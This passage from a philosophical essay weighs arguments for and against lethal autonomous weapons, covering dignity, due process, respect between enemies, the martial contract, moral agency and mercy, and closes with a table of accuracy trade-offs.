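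A defender of Heyns could answer that some of this is wrong too. Many people have condemned signature strikes for much the same reason. But the artillery is harder to condemn, since hardly any army could fight if someone had to consider each enemy gunner before firing. So either dignity doesn't require a fresh decision about every person, or war nearly always violates it and autonomous weapons are one more example.

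### Becoming a data point

Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First*, want opponents of autonomous weapons to emphasise dignity, because better engineering is more likely to resolve complaints about accuracy than objections based on dignity. They worry that victims become data points for machines that do not understand what it means to take a life. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* makes a more Kantian argument that if it is wrong to treat a person as a mere means, it also seems wrong to let a mere means decide how someone is treated.

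Lim (2019) points out in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* that merely asserting that autonomous weapons threaten dignity begs the question. The Kantian version of the argument offers a reason, but that reason would rule out too much. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients with equal claims to it, so the doctors toss a coin. The coin is a mere means, yet tossing it seems respectful because each patient gets the same chance.

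The coin toss may be acceptable because the doctors have already considered both patients, and the result doesn't depend on what either of them deserves. But a targeting system determines whether a particular man has lost his protection from attack. Because that question is about him, it is more plausible that he can expect a person to answer it.

Heller distinguishes this worry about the killer from a claim about the victim's experience. The legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen cites data on drone killings in Yemen to argue that people suffer more when machines target them than when soldiers do. Heller replies that those drones had human pilots, so the data can't show a special fear of autonomy, and that someone under a falling missile can't know whether a human or a machine chose the target. He adds that some people might prefer to be killed by a machine. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh thinks that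 being killed by a human who could take pity but doesn't may add anguish to the horror of dying. The lawyer Jens David Ohlin notes that a machine wouldn't kill anyone out of racial or religious hatred.

These replies are convincing about fear and pain, but people can be wronged without ever noticing. Haiden's examples are desecrating a corpse and cheating on a partner who never finds out. Rosert and Sauer describe a wrong of this kind, so their argument doesn't depend on whether the victim can tell one missile from another.

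Writers also disagree about whose dignity is at stake. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Human Dignity*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, argues that the people wronged are the living, who hand over to machines their own right and responsibility to think about hard questions of value. Haiden attributes a related argument to Amanda Sharkey, that the weapons deprive the people who launch them of a chance to make moral decisions, and replies that those people still decide whether to launch. Even if something is lost here, it is a poor reason to accept more deaths. It would be odd for a soldier to let more farmers die to preserve his own chance to decide.

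### Justice and the right to object

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, bases his objection on the nature of justice. No law foresees every case, so people have to interpret it. Asaro sees the right to due process as essentially a right to question a rule, or its application to you, and get a reasoned answer from a human. In his view, replacing a judge with software would take that right away, however good the software's verdicts were. He applies this argument to every state decision about a person's human rights, of which a decision to kill is the gravest. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he also argues that machines can't replace soldiers because they can't appreciate the value of a human being or give reasons for what they do.

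The law of war leaves a lot to interpretation. Under the ICRC's guidance, a civilian directly participates in hostilities only if the act is likely to do enough harm, is likely to do it directly, and is intended to help one side. Someone who steals weapons from a base might lack that intention. Asaro thinks that applying such guidance requires an understanding of causes, motives and local society, and he doubts that anyone can program that understanding into a machine.

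However, nobody in a battle gets a hearing. The man at the bakery can't question the rule about armed men, or explain that he is on his way home, whether a drone or a frightened nineteen-year-old has found him. If due process requires a chance to object, the machine doesn't deprive him of one, because he never had it. Asaro's argument applies much better to killings that resemble punishment, where officials keep a file on a named man for months and somebody could at least argue his side. If an official has to listen to that argument, the man gets some of what a court would give him.

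Asaro also requires the human to have the time, training and information to deliberate. He thinks that a badly trained person who confirms targets from a list on a screen may be no better than an automaton. So if his argument works, it counts against much human authorisation as well as autonomous weapons.

### Respect between enemies

Sparrow has conceded that an officer may stand in some relation to people she can't identify, but he still thinks that launching an autonomous weapon treats them with disrespect. He accepts Nagel's principle that we must treat even an enemy as a subject, and adds that what counts as respectful treatment is partly a matter of convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse, for example, is a war crime because it expresses contempt, even though it doesn't hurt him, and ideas about what shows contempt for the dead can change. Sparrow says that most people already feel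 that sending a robot to kill someone expresses a profound disrespect for the value of his life. He concludes that it is disrespectful, and that the weapons are evil in themselves.

This need not be circular, although it looks that way. A rude gesture insults people because they take it as an insult, and a visitor who knows what it means can't excuse it by saying that it does no physical harm. The difficulty is that conventions change. If people grew used to autonomous weapons over thirty years, the disrespect would presumably fade, even though the weapons and the deaths were the same. Sparrow accepts that what counts as respect may change while the duty to show it remains, and he hopes that a treaty will entrench the present feeling against these weapons.

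Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, reply that public hostility needs critical assessment before it can show that a weapon is evil in itself. They also point out that the methods of war usually put in that category, such as poison gas, napalm and starvation, cause gratuitous suffering, which autonomous weapons don't. *Robots and respect*, an earlier response to Sparrow, suggests that sending machines instead of soldiers would be consistent with an ordinary understanding of respect if the army could expect to kill fewer civilians that way.

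Haiden compares sending autonomous weapons to a newspaper sending a critic with no appreciation of music to review a pianist. Even if she does her job earnestly, the newspaper has slighted him a little. Yet he might be glad she came, because many people read her and the review will help his career. People can often take the same act as a slight or as a favour. The farmers in the opening case might well find it more insulting to send whatever kills more of them.

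Some writers hold that respect requires the killer to share the danger. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn argue that killing brings no honour unless a human being risks sacrifice. Ulgen argues that an army that replaces its soldiers with machines places their dignity above the target's. Heller answers that this would condemn sniping, high-altitude bombing and nearly all other killing in modern war. He also cites the philosopher Bradley Jay Strawser's principle that it is wrong to order someone to take an unnecessary and potentially lethal risk for the sake of some good. Heller is surely right that an army shouldn't expose its own people just to make a fight more equal. Risk also can't be what distinguishes the officer at headquarters from the drones, because she is in no particular danger either.

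### A contract between soldiers

Skerker and colleagues think Sparrow noticed a real wrong but didn't find its source. They begin their own explanation by asking why soldiers may kill one another at all.

People have a duty to support just institutions, abroad as well as at home, because those institutions protect other people's rights. Supporting them sometimes means giving up a claim one would otherwise have. A foreign police officer doesn't violate a tourist's rights when he properly orders her to leave a street, because she has in effect ceded to him her claim against such orders. A soldier cedes much more by enlisting, because he gives enemy soldiers permission to target him, provided that those soldiers follow the rules of war and serve a basically just state. They give him the same permission, so each side can defend its country without wronging the other side's soldiers. Skerker and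 colleagues call these terms the martial contract. They don't claim that soldiers actually sign one, only that we can model soldiers as having agreed to it.

The soldier has ceded only part of his right to life, because if he had waived it altogether, anyone could shoot him. He has ceded that part only to beings that can have duties. Skerker and colleagues say such beings must be able to act intentionally and in response to reasons, have interests that matter morally, understand how their own rights and duties relate to other people's, and hold back when they should. They argue that to grasp what someone's life means to him, you have to experience what your own means to you, which takes some awareness that you will die and projects that you care about. They find it incredible that a machine could fear death or savour life, and conclude that soldiers can't cede any part of their right to life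 to one.

They also think an officer can't get round this by killing through the machine. An accountant whose client lets him see her financial records isn't entitled to send them to another firm, and an executive can't hand his authority in a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. Likewise, the enemy has given the officer permission to target him, but she may not pass it on to a machine that could never have received it directly. If the drone wounds him, he can reasonably resent her, although he couldn't reasonably resent an opposing soldier who had shot him according to the rules.

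Under the contract, long-range weapons differ from autonomous ones. A missile officer in a submarine may never see the people he kills, but he does the targeting and can understand what he is doing. An autonomous weapon is more like a pack of trained dogs. Skerker and colleagues think an army that sent dogs, children or sadistic killers would also wrong the soldiers it attacked, because none of these can bear the relevant duties.

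Skerker and colleagues consider a dilemma. If the machine is simple, it is a tool the officer uses for targeting. If it is sophisticated enough to follow the moral rules of war, it must be a moral agent, and soldiers could cede their rights to it after all. They accept the first claim. Against the second, they argue that a machine might follow the rules better than soldiers do overall, without understanding anything about morality, because it detects more and reacts faster. Soldiers sometimes break the rules by weighing moral considerations badly, but they also do so by getting the facts wrong, as when one mistakes a camera for a gun, or by knowing what to do and reacting a moment too late.

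That seems correct, but their position on simple machines has an awkward result. An ordinary landmine is a simple tool, so under the contract a soldier who steps on one has no complaint about what selected him. If engineers add a camera, and software that recognises soldiers and spares children, the mine selects its own targets, and by the same reasoning whoever lays it wrongs the soldiers it kills. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) discussed the same case in connection with a different argument. They conceded that the clever mine faces an objection that the crude one doesn't, but said we have to weigh this against the clever mine's ability to spare people who shouldn't be attacked.

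Another problem with the contract is that Skerker and colleagues set conscripts aside because their case needs a more complicated argument, yet conscripts do much of the fighting in large wars. It is also unclear that soldiers would refuse to include machines in the terms. Anyone who might one day lie wounded or want to surrender has a strong interest in facing whatever is least likely to shoot him then. Skerker and colleagues would call this a category mistake, since a machine can't receive permission. But the soldier could permit the officer to attack him with a machine, just as a client could agree beforehand that her accountant may use another firm. The examples of the accountant and the executive show that delegating requires permission, but not that such permission is impossible to give.

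Skerker and colleagues also deny that an officer who sends a sophisticated machine is targeting the people it kills. Whether she is depends on how much her instruction left open. When she sends it over the square kilometre, she does seem to be targeting the tank crews, so they have no special complaint under the contract, though the man at the bakery has a better one. Even where the objection holds, Skerker and colleagues take no position on whether it outweighs good consequences, and they disclose that one of the three doesn't find death by robot any worse than death by terrorist.

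### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

Purves and colleagues make two objections, one about whether a machine could judge well and the other about why it acts. The first is that nobody can codify moral judgement. Many philosophers think that you can't work out what to do in every situation from a list of principles unless you already have the judgement to apply it. Jonathan Dancy is the best-known philosopher who doubts that morality consists of principles at all. But defenders of principles often agree that rules aren't enough. John Stuart Mill thought that every rule of conduct needs exceptions, and W. D. Ross thought that when duties conflict, all anyone can do is study the situation and form a considered opinion.

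Suppose a rule tells the drones to spare anyone who drops his rifle. It needs an exception for a man who drops an empty rifle to throw a grenade, and that exception needs its own exception for a man who is only trying to get rid of the grenade. A sensible soldier might handle all these cases without having been told about them beforehand. If a computer can only follow explicit rules, it will eventually meet a case that its rules handle badly.

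That last assumption is the weak one, because engineers don't have to write a list of moral rules for a system that learns from examples. Philosophers who deny that morality is codifiable often think that children acquire judgement in a somewhat similar way, through upbringing and particular cases rather than a code. Their view therefore gives little reason to think that a machine couldn't learn to match a good person's verdicts. Finding the examples may be hard, because thoughtful people disagree about which killings in past wars were justified, but that doesn't show that training must fail.

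Bad judgement would be a failure of accuracy, which long and honest trials would reveal. The codifiability argument may be a good reason to doubt that drones like those in the opening case will ever exist, but it can't explain what would be wrong with using them if they did.

### Killing for the right reasons

The other objection is meant to apply even if the machine always reaches the correct verdict. Purves and colleagues argue that the machine wouldn't act for the right reasons, because it doesn't act for reasons at all. On one influential account, acting for a reason involves a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. On another, it involves taking some fact to count in favour of what you do. Both accounts require a mind with attitudes of its own, which Purves and colleagues think these machines lack.

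To show why this matters, Purves and colleagues describe a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. When a country populated mainly by that group invades his own, he joins the army and kills many of the invaders, always within the rules. They also describe a sociopathic soldier who kills only lawful targets but is unmoved by any moral reason. Most of us would rather not have either man in the army, even if neither ever kills anyone he shouldn't. Purves and colleagues admit that armies can't screen out every sociopath, but they think it would be much worse to make it a policy to send large numbers of them to war. They regard autonomous weapons as relevantly similar to sociopathic soldiers.

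The racist is the more disturbing of the two, but he is less like a machine, because he has terrible reasons for killing and a machine has none. Skerker and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier article, acknowledge that if most soldiers killed from evil motives, the concern about acting for the wrong reasons would lead us to welcome machines in their place.

Most soldiers probably don't kill from evil motives, but few seem to be thinking about justice either. Heller says that in the heat of battle most want to survive. Fear is a more respectable reason than hatred, and a soldier who fires at a man shooting at him can at least say he was defending himself. Many others fire because they have practised it, or because the sergeant has started firing. If their killings are acceptable, having the right reasons can't be a strict condition of acceptable killing in war.

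The right reasons might also belong to somebody else. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and gives a shock without caring about the patient, and nobody minds, because the cardiologist who prescribed it cared. Perhaps it is likewise enough that the officer has a good reason for sending the drones, such as stopping an attack on a village. Purves and colleagues reject the related suggestion that motives don't matter when people act officially, since we care about a police officer's motives even when she is doing her job. But a defender of the drones could agree that motives matter and say the officer has good ones. That reply, too, works better for the tank crews in the square kilometre than for the man at the bakery.

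Skerker and colleagues avoid the problem of thoughtless soldiers by requiring only the *capacity* to act for moral reasons, even if the soldier never uses it. It is hard to see what the victim gains from this unused capacity, except possibly a grievance. A soldier who could have considered him but didn't has failed him, and his family can hold that against the soldier in a way they can't hold it against a machine. That grievance has some value, but few families would choose it over a life.

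Purves and colleagues don't consider their objection decisive. In a passage Heller quotes, they say that if autonomous weapons reduced civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000, the reduction might very well override the fact that the weapons don't act for the right reasons. They leave open what should happen if the weapons saved nine people.

### The moral room

The philosopher Linda Eggert considers what the machine's lack of moral agency means for the rights of the people it kills. If you have a right that I not harm you, I have a duty not to harm you, and I violate your right by breaching that duty. An autonomous weapon has no duties. So if one kills an innocent woman, and nobody who built or launched it breached a duty, it is hard to say how anyone violated her rights.

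Eggert finds it inadequate to call the woman's death bad luck, like a lightning strike or a shark attack, because she had a right not to be killed and a right ought to count for more than that. Another possible answer is that something can violate a right without being a moral agent, as Judith Thomson once argued. Jeff McMahan objected to Thomson that a falling boulder or a charging tiger is under no moral constraint and so can't violate a right, and Eggert suspects that the same difficulty will arise with machines.

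She also considers building a weapon that behaves exactly as if it had duties. This recalls John Searle's thought experiment about a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by looking up the symbols in a rulebook. People outside think he understands Chinese. Mahi Hardalupas adapted the example into a "moral room", in which the person inside looks up answers to moral problems. The answers may all be correct even if the person doesn't understand why.

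Eggert thinks that autonomous weapons would lack *moral receptiveness*. Someone who has it can perceive the moral features of a situation as moral and reason about how they bear on one another, even in unfamiliar situations. They also want to get the decision right and have scruples about getting it wrong. In Eggert's view, some decisions should be difficult. A mother who felt no conflict when forced to choose which of her children to save would have missed something important, even if no other choice would have been better. Eggert doesn't think that every decision requires moral receptiveness. Sorting recycling doesn't, but defendants may have a decisive interest in being sentenced by someone who has it. She leaves open exactly which decisions require it, but thinks that the most important cases are likely to include those in which someone infringes an innocent person's rights to prevent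 something worse.

Heller cites other work by Eggert as an example of the view that killing ought to weigh on the killer. He replies that hardly anyone in a firefight contemplates what it means to take a life, and quotes Lim, who thinks a battlefield is arguably the worst place to expect such reflection. Some soldiers suffer later, but many who kill from a distance apparently don't. Numerous studies have found much lower rates of post-traumatic stress disorder among drone operators than among soldiers in close combat, and one found even fewer psychiatric symptoms among pilots of crewed aircraft. One drone pilot told the writer Peter Singer that the work was "like a video game". Heller adds that whoever programs or launches an autonomous weapon can also be troubled by what it does.

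Rates of trauma aren't a very good measure of scruples. A person can think hard about a killing, decide that it was justified, and sleep well afterwards, while another can have nightmares about an explosion without ever wondering whether to fire. But Heller has identified a problem for Eggert's contrast, because armies drill recruits to react without deliberating and give them rules of engagement to apply. A tired soldier at a checkpoint who fires because a car has passed the second marker is not so different from the man with the rulebook.

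Unlike a machine, the soldier can set the rules aside. He may notice that the driver is an old man who hasn't understood the signs, and feel that it would be monstrous to shoot. This matters to the old man only because the soldier then holds fire, and a machine that reliably held fire would serve him just as well. Moral receptiveness has a value separate from the outcome only when the soldier does fire, and is right to, and it then consists in his minding that he has killed someone. Many people would rather their killer minded, but it seems doubtful that anyone has a right to this, given how seldom soldiers at war have done so.

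### Would a machine that understood be enough?

Haiden thinks critics who say machines can't value human life have misdescribed their own objection. A sophisticated machine might deliberate at length about how to preserve life, and take risks that no exhausted soldier would take to avoid killing. In that sense it would value life very highly. But it wouldn't be conscious, meaning there would be nothing it is like to be that machine, so it couldn't appreciate from its own case that people have a point of view. Haiden concludes that the real issue is violence by non-conscious things against conscious beings. He finds no argument that such violence always violates dignity, and thinks we first have to settle which acts express respect for conscious life.

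Suppose that engineers built a machine that had experiences, dreaded its own end and understood why killing is terrible. Purves and colleagues could no longer object that it doesn't act for reasons, nor Eggert that it lacks moral receptiveness. Soldiers could perhaps cede rights to it under the martial contract. Heyns would be wrong about what machines are by nature. Asaro would probably still object, because he says that officials who decide about human rights must themselves be human, whatever a machine can do. His reason is that justice for humans must rely on human reason, but if the machine reasoned as well as we do and cared about the same things, it isn't clear why it should matter that the reasoner isn't human.

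It would be very hard to know that such a machine existed. A moral room gives the same answers as a mind, so we could not tell the two apart through trials or conversation. Chatbots already discuss the value of life fluently, but fluency alone does not show whether they appreciate it. An army that wanted to use the machines would also have a strong incentive to believe that they did. If it were right, it would have to ask whether it was permissible to send them to war.

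A requirement of public authorship might exclude even a conscious machine. Dorfman and Harel argue that a people ruled by a wise foreign administrator is unfree. That administrator is conscious and may be deeply moral, and a conscious machine could be in the same position. But a foreigner in the French Foreign Legion can kill for France, and if public authorship doesn't require citizenship, it may not require being human either. A machine that could argue with its colleagues, accept correction from ministers and defer to the public's view might qualify as much as the legionnaire does.

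The two kinds of argument would therefore exclude different killers. A conscientious mercenary may have all the moral understanding Eggert requires, but Dorfman and Harel would deny that he fights in anyone's name. A sociopathic colonel who defers to her government might meet Dorfman and Harel's condition, but Purves and colleagues would not want her deciding who dies.

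## Laws that permit killing and the freedom not to fire

Most of the arguments so far for keeping a human in the decision to kill concern killings that go ahead. Another concerns people a soldier could lawfully have killed but chose not to.

George Orwell described deciding not to shoot an enemy soldier in his memoir of the Spanish Civil War. The man, presumably carrying a message, jumped out of a trench and ran along the parapet in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell was a poor shot and would probably have missed him at a hundred yards, but he wrote that he held his fire partly because the trousers made the man "visibly a fellow-creature" rather than one of the "Fascists" he had come to shoot at.

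The political philosopher Michael Walzer retells the story in *Just and Unjust Wars*, along with others about soldiers who caught an enemy bathing, smoking or enjoying the sun and didn't want to shoot. The laws of war would have let them shoot, but Walzer thinks their refusal is central to our rules about war, because seeing the man as a fellow creature means recognising that he has a right to life.

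### A permission that nobody has to use

Two international lawyers, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), build on these stories in *Programmed to Obey*. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons follow the law at least as well as soldiers do. They point out that the law of war forbids some attacks and permits others, but never requires anyone to attack a lawful target. A soldier with an enemy in her sights can therefore decline to fire, and so can her superiors. An autonomous weapon can't decline, because once launched it attacks whatever fits its instructions. Armies that now attack only some lawful targets might end up attacking all of them, all the time.

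Part of this is a worry about the number of deaths, which accuracy doesn't measure. A brigade that switched to more accurate weapons could kill fewer people wrongly but far more people overall. This worry doesn't arise in the opening case, because the drones there do only as much damage to the enemy as the officer would, but that isn't guaranteed with real weapons.

The rest of the argument would apply even if the number of deaths stayed the same. Shany and Shereshevsky connect human dignity with having some control over one's own life, and quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that an autonomous person is part author of his life. A soldier who can refuse to shoot has some of that control, and the enemy in front of him can hope to be spared. They think that when a machine replaces the soldier, everyone involved has to regard the outcome as fixed.

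The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus had already made the central point in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018). Like Heller, he thinks these weapons carry out targeting decisions that their programmers made. But he objects that they lack "the ability to do otherwise: not to shoot the target". A soldier might put down his gun because he pities the man he was about to kill. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), he adds that removing people from the moment of firing makes it impossible to revise a decision to kill.

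Heyns imagined a decision-maker who says "It's lawful, but it's awful" and doesn't attack. His example is Franz Stigler, a German pilot who came upon a damaged Allied bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for the Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety.

Unlike both writers, Shany and Shereshevsky base their argument on choice rather than compassion. Anyone who praises soldiers' compassion must also account for soldiers' anger and cruelty, and Shany and Shereshevsky hope to avoid that debate. For them, a soldier who holds fire on a whim exercises the choice that matters just as much as one who does so out of pity.

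The legal premise doesn't fully fit the stories, though. The law of war leaves armies free not to attack, but a private ordered to fire at a lawful target usually has no right to refuse, and his own army may punish him if he does. Shany and Shereshevsky would probably answer that the ability to refuse is enough, even if he would be punished for using it. Leveringhaus goes further and says that human agency consists in refusing to carry out an order. They therefore partly value a capacity for disobedience, which armies don't usually consider a virtue.

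### How much mercy can weigh

One of two caveats that Shany and Shereshevsky attach to their argument is that a large enough gain could outweigh it, particularly if the weapons greatly reduced harm and suffering. They hold a threshold view, claiming only to have raised how large that gain must be.

Leveringhaus reaches the same position and gives a clearer reason for it. Enemy combatants have no moral claim to be spared, so mercy towards them, though desirable, is a weak reason to accept mistakes. Suppose that over one summer the officer spares two enemy fighters whom the drones would have killed, and wrongly kills three farmers whom the drones would have spared. Her mercy has come at the expense of people who, unlike the fighters, had a claim to be spared. The comparison would be harder if she had let twenty conscripts go, because their lives matter too, even though the law allowed her to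 kill them.

The other caveat is that a machine might be built to hold fire when the law would let it attack. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that this would weaken their argument, especially the part about armies using their full legal permission to kill. They are less sure how it would affect the part about choice, since the restraint would itself be programmed. They also see few signs that states plan to build such machines, and warn that a machine that copied human restraint might also copy human vengefulness.

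### Sparing people at random

In the crudest version, which would be easy to build, engineers could add a random-number generator so that the drones spare one lawful target in twenty. An enemy fighter would have some hope, perhaps a better chance than many soldiers would give him, and nobody could predict whether he would live. The army would also no longer be killing everyone the law permits it to kill.

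Yet hardly anyone would think that this drone had done what Orwell did. Orwell held his fire because of something he noticed about the man, whereas the drone would have let him go whatever he was wearing. War already spares people by chance, without anyone showing them mercy. A mortar shell, for example, kills whoever happens to be near where it lands, while men further along the trench survive. Leveringhaus compares an autonomous weapon's selection of one combatant over another to such a shell.

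A machine can also be made unpredictable, by using a random number, and this is a problem for Shany and Shereshevsky because they put so much weight on an open outcome. They could reply that a soldier who acts on a whim at least makes the choice himself, while nobody chooses the random number. But a soldier could also toss a coin to decide whether to fire each time he had an enemy in his sights. He would be choosing freely, and most people would find him frightening. Choice seems valuable here mainly when it responds to the person who might die, and in that case the argument depends on something like compassion after all.

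A more sophisticated drone could respond to the person. Engineers might train it on many cases in which thoughtful soldiers held fire, until it spared half-dressed messengers, bathers, and people in odd situations that nobody had listed. Calling this restraint scripted is misleading, because no one would have written a rule for each case. Like the old man at the checkpoint, a messenger spared by this drone would lack only somebody to thank. That may be a real loss, because mercy is partly a relation between two people, but the messenger would surely accept it.

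If the drone had killed him instead, he might have lost the hope that someone would relent, though people under attack seldom know whether a person or a machine chose them as targets.

### Compassion and cruelty

Campaigners often make a broader claim about compassion, which Human Rights Watch calls a key safeguard against the killing of civilians. Heller (2023) thinks they count only its successes. Compassion can't prevent mistakes, because a soldier who takes a farmer for a fighter doesn't know there is a civilian to spare. Heller cites Gregory McNeal's estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. He says we also have to count the times when soldiers could have felt compassion but murdered civilians anyway. When he wrote, the Early Warning Project listed twenty places where somebody was deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year.

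Heller also doubts that only people can refuse an unlawful order. Engineers might build in a rule against attacking anyone the weapon identifies as a civilian, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that changing such rules should require two-key permission. That would stop a rogue colonel, but it would do less to stop a government that wanted a massacre. The government would need only two people to turn the keys, whereas with human troops it needs many who are willing to shoot.

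Shany and Shereshevsky, however, are mainly concerned with enemy soldiers, whom the law doesn't protect. Heller replies that mercy toward them is too rare to matter, because nearly 90 per cent of soldiers will kill in combat when the law entitles them to. But the Vietnam War figure he relies on is the share of soldiers who shoot at the enemy, and it doesn't measure how often those same soldiers let someone go.

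His better objection comes from another of Walzer's stories. At Anzio in the Second World War, some British soldiers saw a German who was enjoying the spring day so much that he hadn't noticed he was exposed. They debated whether to kill him and decided to scare him away. Their sergeant told them they should have shot him, because his friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were.

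The sergeant had a point, because the soldiers' mercy put everyone in their trench at risk. Heller adds that they couldn't know what the German would do next, and that he might have gone on to execute prisoners. Leveringhaus accepts that mercy can be wrong, for example toward a militia about to commit a massacre, but he thinks it is unlikely to stop an army from functioning. Heller answers that this holds only while mercy stays rare, because a country defending itself would lose if enough of its soldiers refused to fire. That is true, but it is a weak objection to a freedom that soldiers seldom use. Pardoning every prisoner would likewise wreck the courts, but people can still be glad that presidents may pardon a few.

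In his reply to critics, Heller argues that biases and negative emotions inevitably accompany compassion, and that declining to kill lawful targets is more likely to dehumanise war than to humanise it. Shany and Shereshevsky can answer that the choice they value lies within the law, which forbids cruelty. But any soldier who is able to set orders aside out of kindness is also able to do so out of cruelty.

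In the opening case, at least, the comparison already includes much of this cruelty. The trials count it as a wrongful death if the officer kills a farmer out of hatred, but they give her no credit for letting an enemy fighter go. A defender of human soldiers can fairly ask for her mercy to be counted too.

Mercy like hers may also be unfair. Imagine a soldier who often spares enemies who share his religion but never spares others. He has killed only lawful targets, so measuring his accuracy would not reveal his prejudice. The people he kills have still suffered from it, and a drone that attacked every lawful target would at least have treated all of them alike. But the people he kills would gain nothing from equal treatment, and the men he spares would die too.

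### Mercy by order

The law of war leaves the choice not to fire to an army as a whole, so a commander can exercise it by giving orders narrower than the law allows. She could tell the drones to attack only armed men moving towards the village, and to spare anyone who is alone, undressed or running away. Like the people who certify a weapon, she would decide before the fighting, with time to think. According to Schieman, Arkin argues that engineers could also program the weapons to be more cautious than soldiers about collateral harm.

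These possibilities show that autonomous weapons need not use force to the legal limit. Heyns said only that lives would be lost if armies calibrated the weapons to do so, as market forces might encourage them to. As a prediction about governments, this is quite plausible, because a commander who is losing can widen the drones' orders in an afternoon and every drone will follow them.

Narrow orders still can't reproduce Orwell's decision to spare a man who was holding up his trousers. He could hardly have written the rule beforehand, since nobody would expect that detail to matter. If an army published a rule that its drones spare men holding up their trousers, enemy soldiers would soon do so to avoid being shot, so mercy towards combatants depends partly on the enemy being unable to count on it.

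Heyns compared autonomous weapons to the mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature decides in advance that everyone convicted of a certain crime must die. Many lawyers think this violates the right to life because the judge can't consider whether another punishment would be enough. Narrowing the list of crimes would help some defendants but wouldn't meet this objection. The comparison is imperfect because a convict in a cell threatens nobody, while an enemy gunner may kill someone in the next minute. It fits better when the enemy poses no immediate threat, such as a soldier taking a bath.

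The objection has less force against weapons that hunt tanks or radars, which rarely do anything that would make an operator hold fire. It also doesn't show that a person must approve each killing. Shany and Shereshevsky would accept a supervisor who can intervene at some point during an attack, and they think even a soldier who follows a computer's recommendation keeps the choice they care about. If the officer can watch the drones' video and call them off after launching them, she can still notice the trousers and decide not to kill.

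### The merciful soldier and the good official

This defence of human decisions fits badly with public authorship. Dorfman and Harel's official defers to the public's point of view. Orwell did nearly the opposite, because he had taken up a rifle for his side and then didn't feel like shooting. The sergeant at Anzio also sounds more like a good official than his men do. If the officer lets a fighter go for the same reason as Orwell, her decision seems to be hers alone, and the citizens whose soldiers may suffer for it could complain that she had no right to be generous on their behalf.

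Someone who cares most about public authorship will therefore want an officer who defers to the citizens and accepts correction, while someone who cares most about mercy will want one who can sometimes forget her official role.

One way to combine legal permission to kill with the freedom not to fire is to treat each as a separate condition for killing. The citizens, through their representatives, authorise the attack, and the person who would carry it out must also be willing. Some hospitals treat abortion similarly, offering it as a public service without requiring any particular doctor to perform it. But a hospital can find another doctor, whereas the enemy may be gone a minute after a soldier holds fire, so her private refusal can decide for everyone whether the attack happens.

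A better answer is that citizens can want their officials to be merciful. The public lets police officers overlook minor offences, and an officer who sends a frightened teenager home with a warning is still acting for the public. Citizens could likewise want their soldiers to hold fire when an enemy is helpless and sparing him puts nobody else in much danger. Dorfman and Harel's idea of a community of practice even fits the scene at Anzio, where the soldiers argued about what to do and a superior told them they had got it wrong. The officer can explain mercy of this kind, and politicians can tell her that she has shown too much or too little.

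But a soldier can't plausibly spare someone on a whim in the citizens' name, any more than she could kill someone on a whim in their name. So public authorship allows mercy that a soldier could justify to the people she serves. That probably includes Orwell's, since he could say that the man was half-dressed, running, and no danger to anyone just then. Shany and Shereshevsky want to protect inexplicable changes of heart as well. Anyone who agrees with them has to accept that a soldier who acts on one is acting for herself and not in the citizens' name.

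## Test cases in which the machine is more accurate

The drones in the opening case wrongly kill fewer people than the officer would, but the size of the difference is unspecified. It matters to anyone who values her decision apart from its results, because they must weigh that value against the additional lives lost. Suppose that 1,000 attacks wrongly kill 50 people when officers select the targets and 30 when drones do. Each wrongful death happens in a separate attack, and the enemy suffers the same damage either way. If the brigade keeps officers in charge of selecting targets, 20 more people are wrongly killed.

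### The price of a human decision

If authorship is only a tie-breaker, the brigade should send the drones, because they would cause 30 deaths per 1,000 attacks and the officers would cause 50. If authorship is a veto, the brigade should keep the officers, even if the drones made no mistakes at all. On the threshold view, the answer depends on how many additional deaths a person would accept to preserve authorship. Keeping the officers means 20 more deaths per 1,000 attacks, so a person who would accept only ten should send the drones, while a person who would accept 25 should keep the officers.

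The extra deaths are easier to judge as a rate per human decision. With a gap of 20, having the brigade's humans make 1,000 decisions leads to 20 more deaths, or one for every 50 decisions. The table holds the officers' total at 50 and varies the drones'.

| Drones wrongly kill | Additional deaths if officers decide | Human decisions per additional death | Tie-breaker | Threshold of 10 | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
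| 50 | 0 | no deaths to trade | officers | officers | officers |
| 49 | 1 | 1,000 | drones | officers | officers |
| 30 | 20 | 50 | drones | drones | officers |
| 10 | 40 | 25 | drones | drones | officers |

Most people who feel drawn to having humans decide would probably accept one additional death more readily than 40. If so, they hold something like a threshold view, even if they have never thought of a number, because the number of additional deaths makes no difference on the veto view.

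A threshold should be a rate, not a total. If the limit were a total of ten deaths, and the drones saved only one life per 1,000 attacks, the brigade would have to stop relying on its officers after 10,000 attacks, even though the attacks themselves had not changed.

The trade-off also depends on how many decisions the officers would really add. When an officer sends drones over a square kilometre that she knows contains only enemy tanks, she has already judged every target. If 600 of the 1,000 attacks were like that, keeping officers in charge of every target would add human authorship to only 400 attacks. If 20 more people died as a result, that would be one death for every 20 decisions added. A brigade that cared about both lives and authorship would do better to use the drones for those 600 attacks and argue only about the rest.

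Nobody who defends a threshold seems to have said where it lies. Purves and colleagues thought a tenfold fall in civilian deaths might justify the weapons. In this case, that would mean drones that wrongly killed five people instead of 50. Shany and Shereshevsky would drop their objection if the improvement were dramatic, but it is unclear whether a fall from 50 to 30 is dramatic enough.

### Heller's complaint about principles

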